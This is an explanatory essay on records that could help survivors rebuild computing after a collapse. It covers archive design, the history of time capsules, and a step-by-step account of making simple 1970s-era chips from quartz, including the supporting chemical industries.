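# Records for rebuilding computing and networking after a civilisational collapse

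## What a collapse would destroy and what records could restore

Recovery records are documents, films or engraved plates stored in advance so that the survivors of a collapse, or their descendants, could rebuild what they had lost. Writers and archivists have proposed them for farming, medicine, metalworking and much else. Computing is an unusually hard case because a computer depends on more industries than almost any other product, and a survivor who opened one would see very little of how it works.

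Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), who simulate ten possible futures over a thousand years in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, describe collapse as a simultaneous breakdown of infrastructure, coordination and technological continuity. In the futures where collapse can happen, they set the share of technology that survives each collapse at between 0.2 and 0.9. They chose these values to fit their scenarios, not from observation, so they are not forecasts. Someone planning a record also most needs to know what survives, and a single share doesn't show whether that is the machines, the factories, the people who ran them, or hardly any of these.

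### Transistors, chips, programs and networks

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals controls whether current can flow between two others. Current gets through two transistors placed one after the other on a wire only when both are on, and through two placed side by side when either is on. Engineers combine arrangements like these into circuits that perform a computer's other functions, such as adding numbers and storing them for later use.

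A chip is a small piece of very pure crystal, usually silicon, with transistors in its surface and metal wiring on top. The factory makes all the transistors together instead of soldering them in one by one. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, and a processor today can have tens of billions.

A program is a list of very simple instructions that the processor carries out, such as fetching a number, adding it to another, or going back to an earlier instruction if the result is zero. Inside the machine, the instructions are numbers, but people rarely write those numbers directly. They write in a programming language and use another program to translate it, so making new software ordinarily requires existing software.

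A network is a set of computers that exchange messages over wires, glass fibres or radio. Besides the equipment, it needs a protocol, a set of agreed rules for exchanging messages, which can be written down on paper. Two computers that follow different rules can't communicate usefully, even over a perfect cable.

Survivors could copy some machines just by looking at them. Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a popular guide to rebuilding civilisation, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could look over an abandoned car, work out which part was the piston and which the crank, and copy what they found. He is much less hopeful about phones. In the book's introduction, which appears in WNYC's *When the Apocalypse Comes, What Will You Have to Offer?* (2014), he writes that the first generation born after a collapse would find the circuits too small to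 see and would not understand their purpose. Making a phone also depends on many other technologies, including those for refining the indium in the touchscreen and printing circuits precisely.

### Restart, salvage and rebuild

What a record has to contain depends on what is left. Restart means switching surviving equipment and networks back on after a failure. One January, a storm with gusts of 110 miles an hour brought down the power line to the house of the British scientist James Lovelock, leaving him without light or heat for 30 hours. In his 1998 essay *A Book For All Seasons*, Lovelock took this as a lesson in how fragile an electrical civilisation is, but the fault was local and the rest of the grid worked. If a whole grid failed, most power stations could not restart alone, because they need some electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. Operators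 have to start the few that can and then bring in the others in a planned order. They need a record of that plan, with the settings and passwords for the equipment on site. It may run to only a few pages, but it has to be on paper and close at hand, and it goes out of date whenever someone changes a machine.

Salvage means keeping and repurposing surviving equipment when nobody can make new chips. Suppose a pandemic leaves an office full of desktop computers, many of them dead, and no supplier. A technician could combine the good parts into fewer, working machines, given wiring diagrams, a list of which parts fit which models, and a copy of the software to install. Salvage records need to cover many models, since no one can know in advance which will survive. They also lose their value as the parts wear out. Dartnell calls the time when survivors can live off leftovers a "grace period".

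Rebuilding means making computers and networks again from raw materials. Solar panels, a seemingly ideal source of power for survivors, would be hard to make because their cells need extremely pure silicon. As Dartnell explained on the podcast, producing it takes essentially the same technology as making computer chips. A record for rebuilding would therefore have to start somewhere near quartz, charcoal and a furnace, and describe each material and tool needed from there. Complete drawings of a current processor would be no use to people at that stage. Dartnell similarly complains that books in ordinary libraries may explain how people do something now but do not teach the earlier steps needed to reach it.

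The same disaster could leave one town able to restart and another able only to salvage, and the second town would have to start rebuilding as its last spare parts failed. 80,000 Hours' show notes for the interview contrast a pandemic that leaves few people but plenty of goods with a nuclear war that brings a radioactive ice age, and suggest that the ideal guide would give quite different advice for each.

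### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the idea began as a service to historians. In 1936 Thornwell Jacobs, the president of Oglethorpe University in Atlanta, published plans for a sealed room of records that people would open in the year 8113. The university sealed the room in 1940. According to Oglethorpe University's *Crypt of Civilization*, it holds more than 640,000 microfilmed pages, along with newsreels, recordings and a Donald Duck doll. The manufacturer Westinghouse took up the idea and in 1938 buried a copper-alloy tube, which it called a time capsule, at the site of the New York World's Fair. Jacobs spoke of an "archaeological duty", and both collections document their age more than they give instructions. Westinghouse did hint at rebuilding technology at least once, in its printed guide to the capsule, *The Book of Record of the Time Capsule of Cupaloy* (1938), which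 suggested that finders with no film projector could recreate one from the photographs and descriptions inside.

By the late 1990s archivists had begun to worry about a digital dark age, a period that later generations know little about because its records were digital and the formats, programs or machines needed to open them have gone. In February 1998 a conference at the Getty Center in Los Angeles brought together the founders of the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of ten thousand years. *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (Brand, 1999) gives the example of old floppy disks whose files may be intact but can't be opened because the disk drives, programs and computers that wrote them have all disappeared. Brand argues that data is easy to store but hard to preserve, because someone has to keep moving it to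 current equipment at constant expense. In University at Buffalo's *Problems With Archiving Electronic Materials May Make 20th Century "Worst-Documented" Period* (1998), the archivist Christopher Densmore predicted that the late twentieth century would be among the worst-documented periods in history.

Some of the 1990s warnings about losing digital records now look too gloomy. *From Dark Age to Golden Age?* recounts that digital preservation was already an established field by 1997, and that many people in it believed technology would leave historians with a better record than before. The discs of a 1986 British national survey seemed likely to become unreadable as the equipment for them grew scarce, but in 2002 a project moved their contents to newer computers. That project relied on a working computer industry. The 1990s debate was mostly about obsolescence in a society that went on prospering,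 whereas a collapse would remove both the existing machines and the usual remedy of moving records to newer ones.

Lovelock's essay, which *Science* published three months after the Getty meeting, dealt with collapse directly. Lovelock wanted a primer of science in plain language, printed on durable paper and good enough that every home and school would own one, so that a copy would always be at hand. According to Science Friday's *How To Survive The Anthropocene*, a version of it appeared eighteen years later as the essay collection *The Earth and I*. Dartnell's *The Knowledge* is closer to a workshop manual. Dartnell tried out some of the processes before describing them, but the book has only about 300 pages, covers mathematics in a single footnote, and by Dartnell's own estimate contains a tiny fraction of what survivors would need.

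Later proposals mostly concern scale and distribution. *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, an entry in an ideas competition, suggests sending paper copies of parts of Wikipedia and ten important books to 100 places that one catastrophe is unlikely to destroy together, such as New Zealand, an Antarctic base and nuclear submarines. Others have proposed kits that add a hand-cranked generator, a radio and a laptop. The philanthropic Future Fund asked for "recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild an industrial technology using only the tools and knowledge survivors would have.

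### Five conditions for a useful record

A record helps only if it survives, someone finds it, and that person can read it, understand it, and act on it with the materials and people available. Suppose, for illustration, that a record had an 80% chance of meeting each of these five conditions, given that it had met the ones before. Its chance of meeting all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Making the record indestructible would raise that only to about 41%. A planner who spends the whole budget on a durable material therefore does little about the other four conditions.

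A passive archive is designed to last without upkeep. One example is the Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk, a piece of nickel less than eight centimetres across, engraved with about 14,000 microscopic pages. Its makers expect it to last for at least 2,000 years, but nobody can add pages to it. A maintained archive survives because people keep checking, repairing and recopying it. *Time, bits, and nickel* (Momméja, 2024) reports that the Internet Archive had 866 billion web pages on 20,000 hard drives in March 2024. The archive's staff replaced 2,453 drives in 2015 alone, nearly seven a day. The collection keeps growing, but it would start to disappear if the replacements stopped.

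Burying a record protects it but also hides it. Westinghouse buried its capsule fifty feet underground and published a Book of Record giving the latitude and longitude to a thousandth of a second of arc, along with advice on detecting buried metal. According to *A 'Time Capsule' Capable of Lasting 5,000 Years* (Charbonneau, 2023), the company sent copies to some 3,000 libraries, museums and religious institutions. It also asked readers to translate the book into new languages. The capsule is a passive archive, but finding it depends on librarians preserving the book for 5,000 years. Dartnell has suggested large, conspicuous markers that would point survivors to their nearest store of knowledge. These would work without librarians, but they would also attract looters. Oglethorpe University put no gold or jewels in its crypt to avoid attracting them.

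A human-readable record is one that a person can read by eye or through a lens. Print and microfilm qualify, as does the Rosetta Disk for anyone with a good enough microscope. A machine-readable record, such as a hard drive or Brand's floppy disks, needs a working device and usually the right program as well. To keep their microfilm readable, the builders of the Oglethorpe crypt packed electric readers, a windmill-driven generator in case there was no electricity, and a hand magnifier that needs no power. The choice of format matters especially for records about computing, because people without a computer can't read a digital file on how to build one.

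Survivors might be able to read the characters in a record without understanding what they mean. Westinghouse's guide gives the example of Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy whose letters scholars in the 1930s could read easily but whose words they could not understand. The company printed a key to English as a precaution. *Permanent Data Encoding (PDE) (2025)* proposes compressing knowledge into three-character codes on paper, wood or metal. By design, anyone could see the codes without a device, but readers would need the printed dictionary to understand them. Ordinary technical prose can present the same problem to a lesser degree. Lovelock thought that survivors would find scientific papers "incomprehensible babble", since even scientists can follow only those in their own specialty. Data can also become unreadable when knowledge of its format is lost. When researchers went back to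 the magnetic tapes from the 1976 Viking landings on Mars, they did not know the format, and the original programmers had died or left NASA. It took months to extract the images.

The last condition, being able to act, depends partly on knowledge that may not be in the record. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, numbers or drawings, such as the ingredients of glass or the temperature of a furnace. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by practice but have not written down, or cannot, such as a glassworker's feel for when the melt is ready. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells, chalk and soda ash, so a recipe and a little patience seem to be enough for some things. Thomas Thwaites, then a student at the Royal College of Art in London, had a harder time in 2008 trying to make a cheap toaster from raw materials. Thwaites dug the materials out of quarries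 and mines, followed a sixteenth-century text to build a small iron furnace, and used a leaf blower for bellows. The resulting toaster was, in Dartnell's word, "primitive", even though Thwaites had shops, transport and a power supply to draw on.

Materials and skill may still not be enough. The Long Now Foundation, which keeps a list of recovery manuals and has worked on some of them, questions whether the main problem is knowing how to remake a technology. After the fall of Rome, people had Roman engineering all around them, but the aqueducts were worthless without a society to maintain them.

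## Making a chip from sand: the steps an archive must describe

A record for rebuilding must describe how to make one particular chip, because almost every temperature, time and chemical strength depends on the design. A simple chip of about 1970, with features near 10 micrometres wide (roughly a seventh of the width of a human hair), is a good choice. Intel's 4004 was a chip of this kind, so survivors who reached this level could make a complete processor. They could check their work with an ordinary microscope. University teaching laboratories still make transistors of roughly this size, so people today could write and test the instructions before storing them.

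### From quartz to pure silicon

Sand is mostly silica, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Smelters use lumps of quartz, a form of silica, because gas has to rise between the pieces and fine sand would block it. They load the quartz into an electric arc furnace with charcoal, coal or wood chips. At around 2,000 °C the carbon removes the oxygen from the silica (SiO2 + 2C → Si + 2CO), and molten silicon collects at the bottom. If there is too much carbon, hard silicon carbide builds up and clogs the furnace, and if there is too little, silicon escapes as silicon monoxide gas. A usable record has to give the proportions by weight, the purity of the quartz, how much ash the carbon may contain, and how to correct either fault.

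*Manufacturing of Silicon Materials for Microelectronics and Solar PV* (Chalamala, 2018) reports that the product is 98 to 99.5% silicon. It still contains far too much iron, aluminium, boron and phosphorus for transistors. Chemists can't filter impurities out of a solid, so they turn the silicon into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32 °C, purify that, and turn it back into silicon. The reaction that makes trichlorosilane is Si + 3HCl → SiHCl3 + H2.

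The archive must specify that crude silicon is turned into trichlorosilane with dry hydrogen chloride gas, not hydrochloric acid. Chalamala's slides describe the silicon as dissolving in hydrochloric acid and label the acid a liquid. A chemist would know what was meant, but survivors who took the slides literally would fail, because silicon hardly reacts with acid in water and trichlorosilane breaks down on contact with water. In the description from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' society, the dry gas enters at the bottom of the reactor and reacts with solid silicon inside. The reactor runs at about 300 °C, and if it gets much hotter, more of the silicon ends up as silicon tetrachloride, which is less useful. Damp gas leaves a silica sludge that blocks the pipes, and trichlorosilane catches fire easily, so the record also needs instructions for drying the gas and finding leaks.

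The vapour from the reactor also carries chlorides of boron and phosphorus. Boron trichloride boils at about 13 °C and silicon tetrachloride at about 58 °C, far enough from trichlorosilane's boiling point for a tall distillation column to separate them. Operators discard the first and last liquid to come over and distil the middle part again. They then mix the purified vapour with hydrogen and pass it into a Siemens reactor, a vessel with cool walls that holds thin silicon rods. An electric current heats the rods to about 1,150 °C, the earlier reaction runs backwards, and pure silicon builds up on them. By Chalamala's figures, only about 15% of the trichlorosilane reacts on each pass, so the plant has to recover and reuse the rest. Working factories already have pure rods, but people making the first batch would not, so a record would have to describe a substitute, such as wire of a heat-resistant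 metal, and how to cut out the contaminated core afterwards.

Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon production processes* gives the purity of today's electronic-grade silicon as ten to eleven nines, or at least 99.99999999%. Chalamala's limit for boron is 0.1 atoms per billion. But makers of simple transistors deliberately add around 20 atoms of boron or phosphorus per billion, so a stray 2 per billion would change the effective amount by only about a tenth. If a record gave only the modern figure, survivors might keep refining their silicon for years after it was pure enough for simple transistors.

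An electrical test can detect two atoms of boron or phosphorus in a billion, which few chemical tests could do. It works because silicon conducts better the more boron or phosphorus it contains. To measure the silicon's resistance, workers could grow a small test crystal, press four needles against it in a row, pass a known current through the outer two and measure the voltage between the inner two. But boron and phosphorus partly cancel each other's effect, so a high resistance does not prove that both are absent.

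Chalamala describes equipment built for industrial volumes. A medium-sized arc furnace has a crucible seven metres across, and a plant that purifies 10,000 tons of silicon a year costs about $500 million. Survivors would need only kilograms of silicon. One kilogram of pure silicon is enough for about 240 wafers, the thin slices on which chips are made, if each is five centimetres across and 0.3 millimetres thick and if cutting and breakage waste two-thirds of the material. At industrial efficiency, smelting takes 12 megawatt-hours per ton and purifying takes 70 to 120, so that kilogram would take about as much electricity as a one-kilowatt heater uses in three to six days. Small equipment would waste more, but a lack of energy is unlikely to stop survivors from making silicon.

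### Growing and slicing the crystal

Silicon from the reactor is a mass of small crystals, and the boundaries between them would spoil the transistors. To make a single crystal by the Czochralski method, workers melt the silicon at 1,414 °C in a fused-silica crucible under argon, a gas that doesn't react with it. They lower a small seed crystal to the surface, then draw it slowly upwards while turning it. Atoms that freeze onto the seed continue its pattern. The workers first grow a thin neck, so that most faults in the crystal end at its sides, and then widen it into the body. Chalamala writes that the crystal-pulling machines of the 1970s were about 14 feet tall and held 30 to 40 kilograms of silicon, though the first crystals were small and easy to handle.

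A knock or a jump in temperature can start stray crystals growing. The ridges along the outside of the main crystal then stop, and the operator has to melt the crystal down and begin again. A record should include a drawing of those ridges and state how fast to pull the crystal (about a millimetre a minute) and how fast to turn it. It should also explain how to grow the first crystal without a seed, by touching the melt with a thin rod and narrowing the neck until only one crystal is left.

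Pulling the crystal also purifies it, because most impurities stay mainly in the liquid when silicon freezes. For each impurity, k is its concentration in the newly frozen solid divided by its concentration in the melt. If the melt starts with concentration C0, and a fraction f of it has frozen, the concentration in the solid forming at that moment is

C = kC0(1−f)^(k−1)

To derive this, let S be the amount of impurity still in the melt, counting the original melt as one unit. The melt's concentration is then S/(1−f), and the new solid takes up k times that, so dS/df = −kS/(1−f). Starting from S = C0, the solution is S = C0(1−f)^k. Multiplying by k/(1−f) gives the equation. The equation assumes that the melt is well stirred and that no impurity moves within the solid, evaporates, or enters from the crucible. It breaks down at the end of the crystal, where it gives an infinite concentration.

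With commonly published values of k, the concentrations in the crystal, as multiples of C0, are:

| Impurity | k | At the start | Half frozen | 90% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| Phosphorus | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.56 |
| Iron | 0.000008 | 0.000008 | 0.000016 | 0.00008 |

Even at the point where 90% of the melt has solidified, the crystal has less than a ten-thousandth of the melt's original iron concentration. It keeps nearly all the boron, so distillation has to remove it beforehand. The concentration of phosphorus, which workers often add on purpose, rises more than fourfold between the top of the crystal and the 90% point, so two wafers from one crystal can behave quite differently. The record should tell workers to discard the tail, number the wafers from the top and measure the resistance of each.

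Before slicing, a factory finds the direction of the crystal's atomic planes with X-rays and cuts a notch to mark it. Survivors might be able to find it by chemical etching instead. Sam Zeloof's *Second IC*, an account of chips made in a home garage, describes etching a wafer in hot potassium hydroxide, which exposes planes sloping at 54.7 degrees. Under a microscope, etch pits look square on a wafer cut in one common direction and triangular on a wafer cut in another.

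Workers then saw the crystal into slices, round the edges so that they don't chip, grind both faces flat with abrasive, dissolve the damaged surface in acid and polish one side to a mirror finish. Scratches show up under a lamp held at a low angle. A modern wafer is flat to within 0.25 micrometres, according to Chalamala. Features 10 micrometres wide can tolerate an error of several micrometres, so here too the record should give the looser figure.

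### Building the transistors

Boron atoms in silicon leave gaps that act as moving positive charges, which makes the silicon p-type. Phosphorus atoms supply extra electrons, which are negative, and make it n-type. Adding either element on purpose is called doping. In a PMOS transistor, two p-type areas lie a short distance apart in an n-type wafer. A thin layer of oxide covers the silicon between them, and a metal gate sits on top of the oxide. A negative voltage on the gate draws positive charges into the silicon between the two areas, so current can flow from one to the other. An NMOS transistor has the types and voltages reversed.

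PMOS is the safer transistor type to start with. Stray positive charge in the oxide, often from sodium, can hold an NMOS transistor permanently on, and sodium is in salt, sweat and dust. Resilience's *The fragility of microprocessors* (2006), an essay by a computer systems engineer, warns that a single grain of salt could ruin every chip on a wafer. Zeloof's first chip, the Z1, was PMOS. Hackaday's *More details on that first home made lithographically produced IC* (2018) lists its four patterns: doped areas, gate oxide, contact holes and metal. A full production run took 66 processes and twelve hours.

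**Oxidation.** Workers slide the wafers into a quartz tube at about 1,000 °C and pass oxygen or steam over them. The surface turns to silica, which insulates the silicon and keeps dopants out. New oxide forms underneath the old, so the oxygen or steam has to get through a thicker and thicker layer, and growth slows down. Bruce Deal and Andrew Grove, of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a law for this in 1965:

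x^2 + Ax = B(t + τ)

Here x is the thickness of the oxide, t is the time in the furnace, and τ is the time it would have taken to grow any oxide already there. While the layer is thin, x^2 is negligible and thickness increases in proportion to time, at a rate B/A set by the speed of the chemical reaction. Once the layer is thick, Ax is negligible and thickness increases with the square root of time, because growth is now limited mainly by how fast the gas can get through the layer.

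For steam at 1,000 °C, Deal and Grove's coefficients are A = 0.226 micrometres and B = 0.287 square micrometres per hour, and τ is zero for a bare wafer. To grow 0.5 micrometres takes

t = (0.5^2 + 0.226 × 0.5) / 0.287 = 0.363 / 0.287 ≈ 1.26 hours,

or about 76 minutes. A full micrometre takes nearly 4.3 hours. For exactly one hour the law predicts 0.43 micrometres, which is close to the 0.40 in the reference page *Thermal oxidation*.

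The record needs more than a formula and two numbers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *HW#2* (2005), a note to students who had misapplied the law, points out that their textbook's steam coefficients were for a pressure of 640 torr, while the problem asked about normal atmospheric pressure, 760 torr. B rises in proportion to pressure, so it is 19% higher at 760 torr. The coefficients also change exponentially with temperature, so linear interpolation between two table entries gives the wrong answer. University of Alberta nanoFAB's *Silicon thermal oxidation calculator* adds that growth depends on the direction of the crystal planes, and that the law underestimates how fast oxides thinner than about 50 nanometres grow in dry oxygen. A record should print measured growth times for these thin oxides.

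Temperature matters most in growing the oxide layer. In *Thermal oxidation*, an hour in steam grows 100 nanometres of oxide at 900 °C and 400 at 1,000 °C. Survivors could check a home-made thermometer against the melting points of silver (962 °C) and gold (1,064 °C). They can judge the thickness afterwards by eye, since thin oxides show colours like those of oil on water. BYU Cleanroom's *Oxide Growth Calculator* links to a chart of these colours. The colours repeat as the layer thickens, so the chart is useful only to someone who already knows the rough thickness. Printed colours fade, so the record should also name each colour in words.

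**Photolithography** prints a circuit pattern on the wafer using light and a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, and no step requires a computer. Workers bake the wafer dry, put a few drops of resist on it and spin it to spread the liquid into an even film. They bake it again, lay a mask (a glass plate with an opaque pattern) over it and shine an ultraviolet lamp through the mask. A developer then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on the type. To make the mask, draughtsmen of the period cut the pattern by hand in coloured film at hundreds of times its final size, then reduced it with a camera.

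Dust leaves holes in the pattern, damp oxide makes the resist peel, and each new mask has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer. In *E143 Lab Report 1*, the engineering student Hui sometimes had to recoat the wafer because the resist had spread unevenly, and never aligned the masks perfectly. A record needs to include spin speeds, baking times and developer strengths. The right exposure time depends on the lamp, so workers should expose strips of a test wafer for different times and choose the best, as photographers do with printing paper.

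The resist may be the hardest chemical to obtain. Zeloof found that suppliers would not ship it to a private address, and tried to make poly(vinyl cinnamate), a resist that Kodak developed in the 1950s. The laboratory glassware cost under $50. An unfiltered mercury lamp exposed the film in seconds, and sunlight also worked. Zeloof spent only two weeks on the project and calls it incomplete. Somebody could finish it now and put the tested recipe in an archive.

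**Etching.** Hydrofluoric acid dissolves oxide wherever the resist has left it bare, but hardly affects the silicon underneath. It also dissolves glass, so workers have to keep it in plastic or wax-lined containers. The University of Notre Dame's *IC Fabrication* (2005), a manual for a student laboratory, opens its list of things to remember with "HF can maim or kill you: Double glove". Stopping too soon leaves a film of oxide that blocks the electrical contact, while waiting too long lets the acid creep sideways under the resist. Hui's class could not watch the etch in progress, so they found the right time by experiment. Workers can check whether the oxide is gone by wetting the surface, because water spreads over oxide but runs off bare silicon.

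**Doping.** Workers coat the wafer with a compound of boron or phosphorus and heat it to about 1,000 °C, so that boron or phosphorus atoms pass through the openings in the oxide into the silicon. A second heating, without the compound, drives them deeper. Depth grows roughly with the square root of time, so going twice as deep takes about four times as long. The atoms also spread sideways. *Study of Device Process Using Minimal Fab Ion Implantation Tool (II)*, by Miura, Hamamoto and colleagues, lists this among the obstacles to making their transistors smaller, and proposes firing the atoms into the wafer with an ion implanter instead. Survivors working at 10 micrometres could do without an implanter, because a spread of one micrometre from each side shortens a 10-micrometre gap between doped regions by only a fifth. The same spread would close a 2-micrometre gap. The four-needle measurement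 works here too, on a spare wafer that goes through the furnace with the others.

**Metal wiring.** After etching holes down to the doped areas, workers put the wafer in a vacuum chamber and boil aluminium off a hot filament, which coats the wafer in a film about a micrometre thick. They print the wiring pattern in resist and remove the unwanted metal with phosphoric acid. Heating the wafer to about 450 °C then improves the contact between aluminium and silicon, but above 577 °C the two melt together, which destroys the transistors. A poor vacuum ruins the film. When Zeloof first set up a chamber for a related coating method, it contained too much oxygen, so the films came out as metal oxides and none of them conducted.

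**Testing and packaging.** Workers touch fine needles to the metal pads of each chip, apply voltages and mark the failures with ink. They should do this in the dark, since ordinary room light raised the leakage current in Zeloof's later transistors about a hundredfold. Every wafer should carry a few isolated transistors and plain strips of metal, which help to trace a fault to a particular step. The workers then scratch the wafer with a diamond and snap it into chips. They glue each good chip into a ceramic case, join its pads to the case's pins with thin wire and seal the lid to keep out damp, which would corrode the aluminium.

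### Yield

Some chips on every wafer fail. The yield is the share that work, and it limits how large a chip a factory can make. Suppose that defects such as dust specks and pinholes fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that any one of them kills a chip. A chip of area A then has AD defects on average, and by the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare random events, the chance that it has none is

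Y = exp(−AD)

At 10 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 10 square millimetres (0.1 square centimetres) would have one defect on average, and exp(−1), or 37%, of such chips would work. A chip of 100 square millimetres would have ten defects on average, and only exp(−10), or about 0.005%, would work. Ignoring waste at the edges, a factory using five-centimetre wafers would get about 70 working small chips per wafer, but would need more than a thousand wafers to get one working large chip. The 4004, at about 12 square millimetres, would have a yield of 30%.

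A rebuilt industry would therefore have to start with small chips, even for large circuits. Designers could divide a circuit of 100 square millimetres among ten small chips, which workers would test before wiring them together. Workers would have to make about 27 chips to get ten good ones, using 2.7 square centimetres of wafer. One working chip of the full size would take more than two square metres. The extra wiring would make the divided circuit slower and bulkier, but survivors could tolerate that.

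In real factories defects tend to cluster, so yields of large chips are somewhat higher than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out mistakes that spoil a whole wafer, such as a wrong furnace setting. Survivors can still use it to check whether a change to the cleaning or the air filter has helped, by counting the good chips and working out D from the yield.

### Why a modern process is the wrong target

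The most advanced factories print features a few tens of nanometres across or smaller, using extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the optics have to be mirrors in a vacuum. Nobody could build such a machine without computers and precision tools from several earlier generations of the industry. The number of steps is almost as serious an obstacle. The Resilience essay, written twenty years ago by someone outside the chip industry, counts about 450 processes comprising several thousand steps. If half the wafers are to get through 3,000 steps without a fatal mistake, each step has to succeed 99.98% of the time. For the Z1's 66 steps, about 99% is enough. A speck of dust too small to affect a 10-micrometre line would ruin a modern circuit. The essay also notes that the loss of a single specialised supplier can stop production. Companies keep their best recipes secret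 and replace them every few years, so an archive would have trouble getting a complete one. The older process has wide tolerances throughout. Lens resolution is roughly 0.61 times the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. With violet light of 410 nanometres, 10-micrometre features need an aperture of only 0.025, which a very modest lens can provide.

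### What small laboratories have made

Several groups have made chips with far less equipment than a commercial factory. Zeloof's Z1 had six transistors, and its successor, the Z2, had 100, with gates 10 micrometres long. When Zeloof wrote about the Z2, fifteen had been made, of which at least one was known to work completely and two had about 80% of their transistors working. This shows that good transistors don't require a cleanroom or very pure chemicals, but a processor needs a much lower fault rate. Even if only about one transistor in 2,300 were faulty, a chip with as many transistors as the 4004 would have a 37% chance of working.

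Zeloof bought the most delicate part ready-made, in a $45 eBay pack of 25 factory wafers that already had a 10-nanometre gate oxide and a layer of silicon for the gates. This let Zeloof avoid the harsh cleaning acids and silane, the toxic and explosive gas that factories use to deposit the gate silicon. The resist and the phosphorus dopant were also commercial products. Survivors following the same recipe would have to carry out the steps that Zeloof skipped.

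Zeloof and two friends later started the Hacker Fab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where students build chip-making tools and publish the designs. Slides from its first year list a cost of $70,000, an area of 600 square feet, power of 4.5 kilowatts and a team of 12 (Hacker Fab, 2023). The best documented tool is a photolithography machine that costs about $3,000. In *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication*, Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues (2025) report that it prints details of 2 micrometres and that the laboratory has used it for hundreds of devices, including NMOS transistors with 5-micrometre gates. Groups at the University of Waterloo and the University of California, Irvine, have built copies, so the written instructions work for people outside the original team. Hacker Fab (2024) aims to build a whole laboratory for under $10,000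 that can make 1,000-transistor chips, but has not yet done so.

The machine needs no mask because a digital projector, controlled by a personal computer, projects the pattern onto the wafer through a microscope lens. The projector contains a chip with millions of tiny moving mirrors, which survivors could not make, and Gonzalez and colleagues say the projector kit is often out of stock even now. They also bought the camera, lenses, motors, resist and developer. Hacker Fab's equipment list includes a plasma etcher bought for $17,400 and a chip-testing station bought for $15,800. Plans like these would be most useful during salvage, while projectors and computers still work. An archive for later generations needs to describe the older method, which uses glass masks.

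Japan's Minimal Fab is a professional system of small machines that each process one wafer at a time. The wafers are only 12.5 millimetres across and travel in sealed containers, so the building needs no cleanroom. According to Nanoindustry, each machine is 29 centimetres wide and 1.44 metres high, and a full line costs $5 million to $10 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a large factory. *Minimal Fab*, by AIST, the national research institute behind the project, says each tool processes a wafer in one minute. At that rate, a line would make about 10,000 wafers a week if it never stopped. Their total area would equal only about 17 of the 300-millimetre wafers used in large factories, but that could still be plenty for a small society.

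In 2019 the Japanese space agency, JAXA, announced a working chip of about 1,000 transistors from the system. According to its *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019), one of JAXA's circuit designers ran the machines, which are fully automatic and require no special skill. In *Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp*, Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues have since reported a working circuit at the level of 1,000 gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out logical operations. Miura and colleagues describe the yield on their logic circuits as practical. These are the most complex chips of the three projects, but they depend on the most elaborate equipment, and the automation that replaces the operator's skill itself contains many chips. *Development and Characterization of Process Cutting Half-inch Wafers off a Large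 Wafer* (Umeyama, Sakai and colleagues, 2016) describes how the wafers are cut from large commercial ones.

A travelling version of Minimal Fab, which its promoters plan to show in Tokyo in December 2026, suggests how a recovering region might divide up chipmaking. Its three machines, carried in a container on a truck, only print wiring patterns. GeekRadar's *Japan’s mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) describes a college programme that already works this way, in which a fixed laboratory makes the transistors and sends out half-finished wafers for students to wire and test. One well-equipped town could supply the same kind of half-finished wafer to several others, and each could wire the transistors into the circuits it needed.

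These projects all started with finished silicon from the existing industry, so together they test oxidation, printing, doping and wiring at a small scale, but not smelting, distillation or crystal growth. Before an archive can offer a complete recipe, somebody will have to build a plant that purifies silicon by the kilogram and record what went wrong.

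## The industries a chip factory depends on

A dependency tree shows which technologies people must have before they can make another. In this one, a chip is at the top. Below it are the materials and machines used to make it, then whatever is used to make those, and so on until each branch ends at something survivors can dig up, grow or salvage.

More of a chip's supply chain depends on sulphuric acid than on any other chemical. Heating it with common salt gives the hydrogen chloride that turns crude silicon into trichlorosilane. It reacts with saltpetre to give nitric acid, which etches silicon and dissolves silver for photographic plates. It reacts with bone ash or phosphate rock to give phosphoric acid, which etches the aluminium wiring, and with the mineral fluorspar to give hydrofluoric acid, which etches the oxide. Sulphuric acid is also used in lead-acid batteries. An archive that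 left out sulphuric acid would be nearly useless to a chipmaker, even if it covered nitric acid well.

Some of the gases are much harder to obtain than others. Anyone with a generator can split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Argon, which protects the molten silicon during crystal growth, makes up about 1% of the air, but it boils at −186 °C, only 3 °C below oxygen, so separating the two takes a plant that liquefies air and distils it carefully. Survivors could purify water by distilling it several times and check it with a resistance meter, because dissolved salts make water conduct. Yeast makes alcohol for cleaning wafers, and heating a salt made from vinegar produces acetone, which strips off old resist.

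Furnace tubes and crucibles need quartz glass, which softens only at around 1,700 °C, so glassworkers shape it with a hydrogen-oxygen flame or an electric arc. Manufacturers make the graphite for heaters and arc-furnace electrodes by baking petroleum coke and pitch, then heating the product electrically to well over 2,000 °C. Mask-making needs a ground and tested lens, and photographic plates made with silver and gelatine from bones. The whole factory also needs steady electricity. At a millimetre a minute, a silicon crystal 20 centimetres long takes more than three hours to pull from the melt. If the power fails, the melt freezes and expands, which will probably crack the crucible.

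### Hydrofluoric acid, followed to the bottom

Workers make hydrofluoric acid by heating powdered fluorspar (calcium fluoride) with concentrated sulphuric acid and dissolving the gas that comes off in water:

CaF2 + H2SO4 → CaSO4 + 2HF

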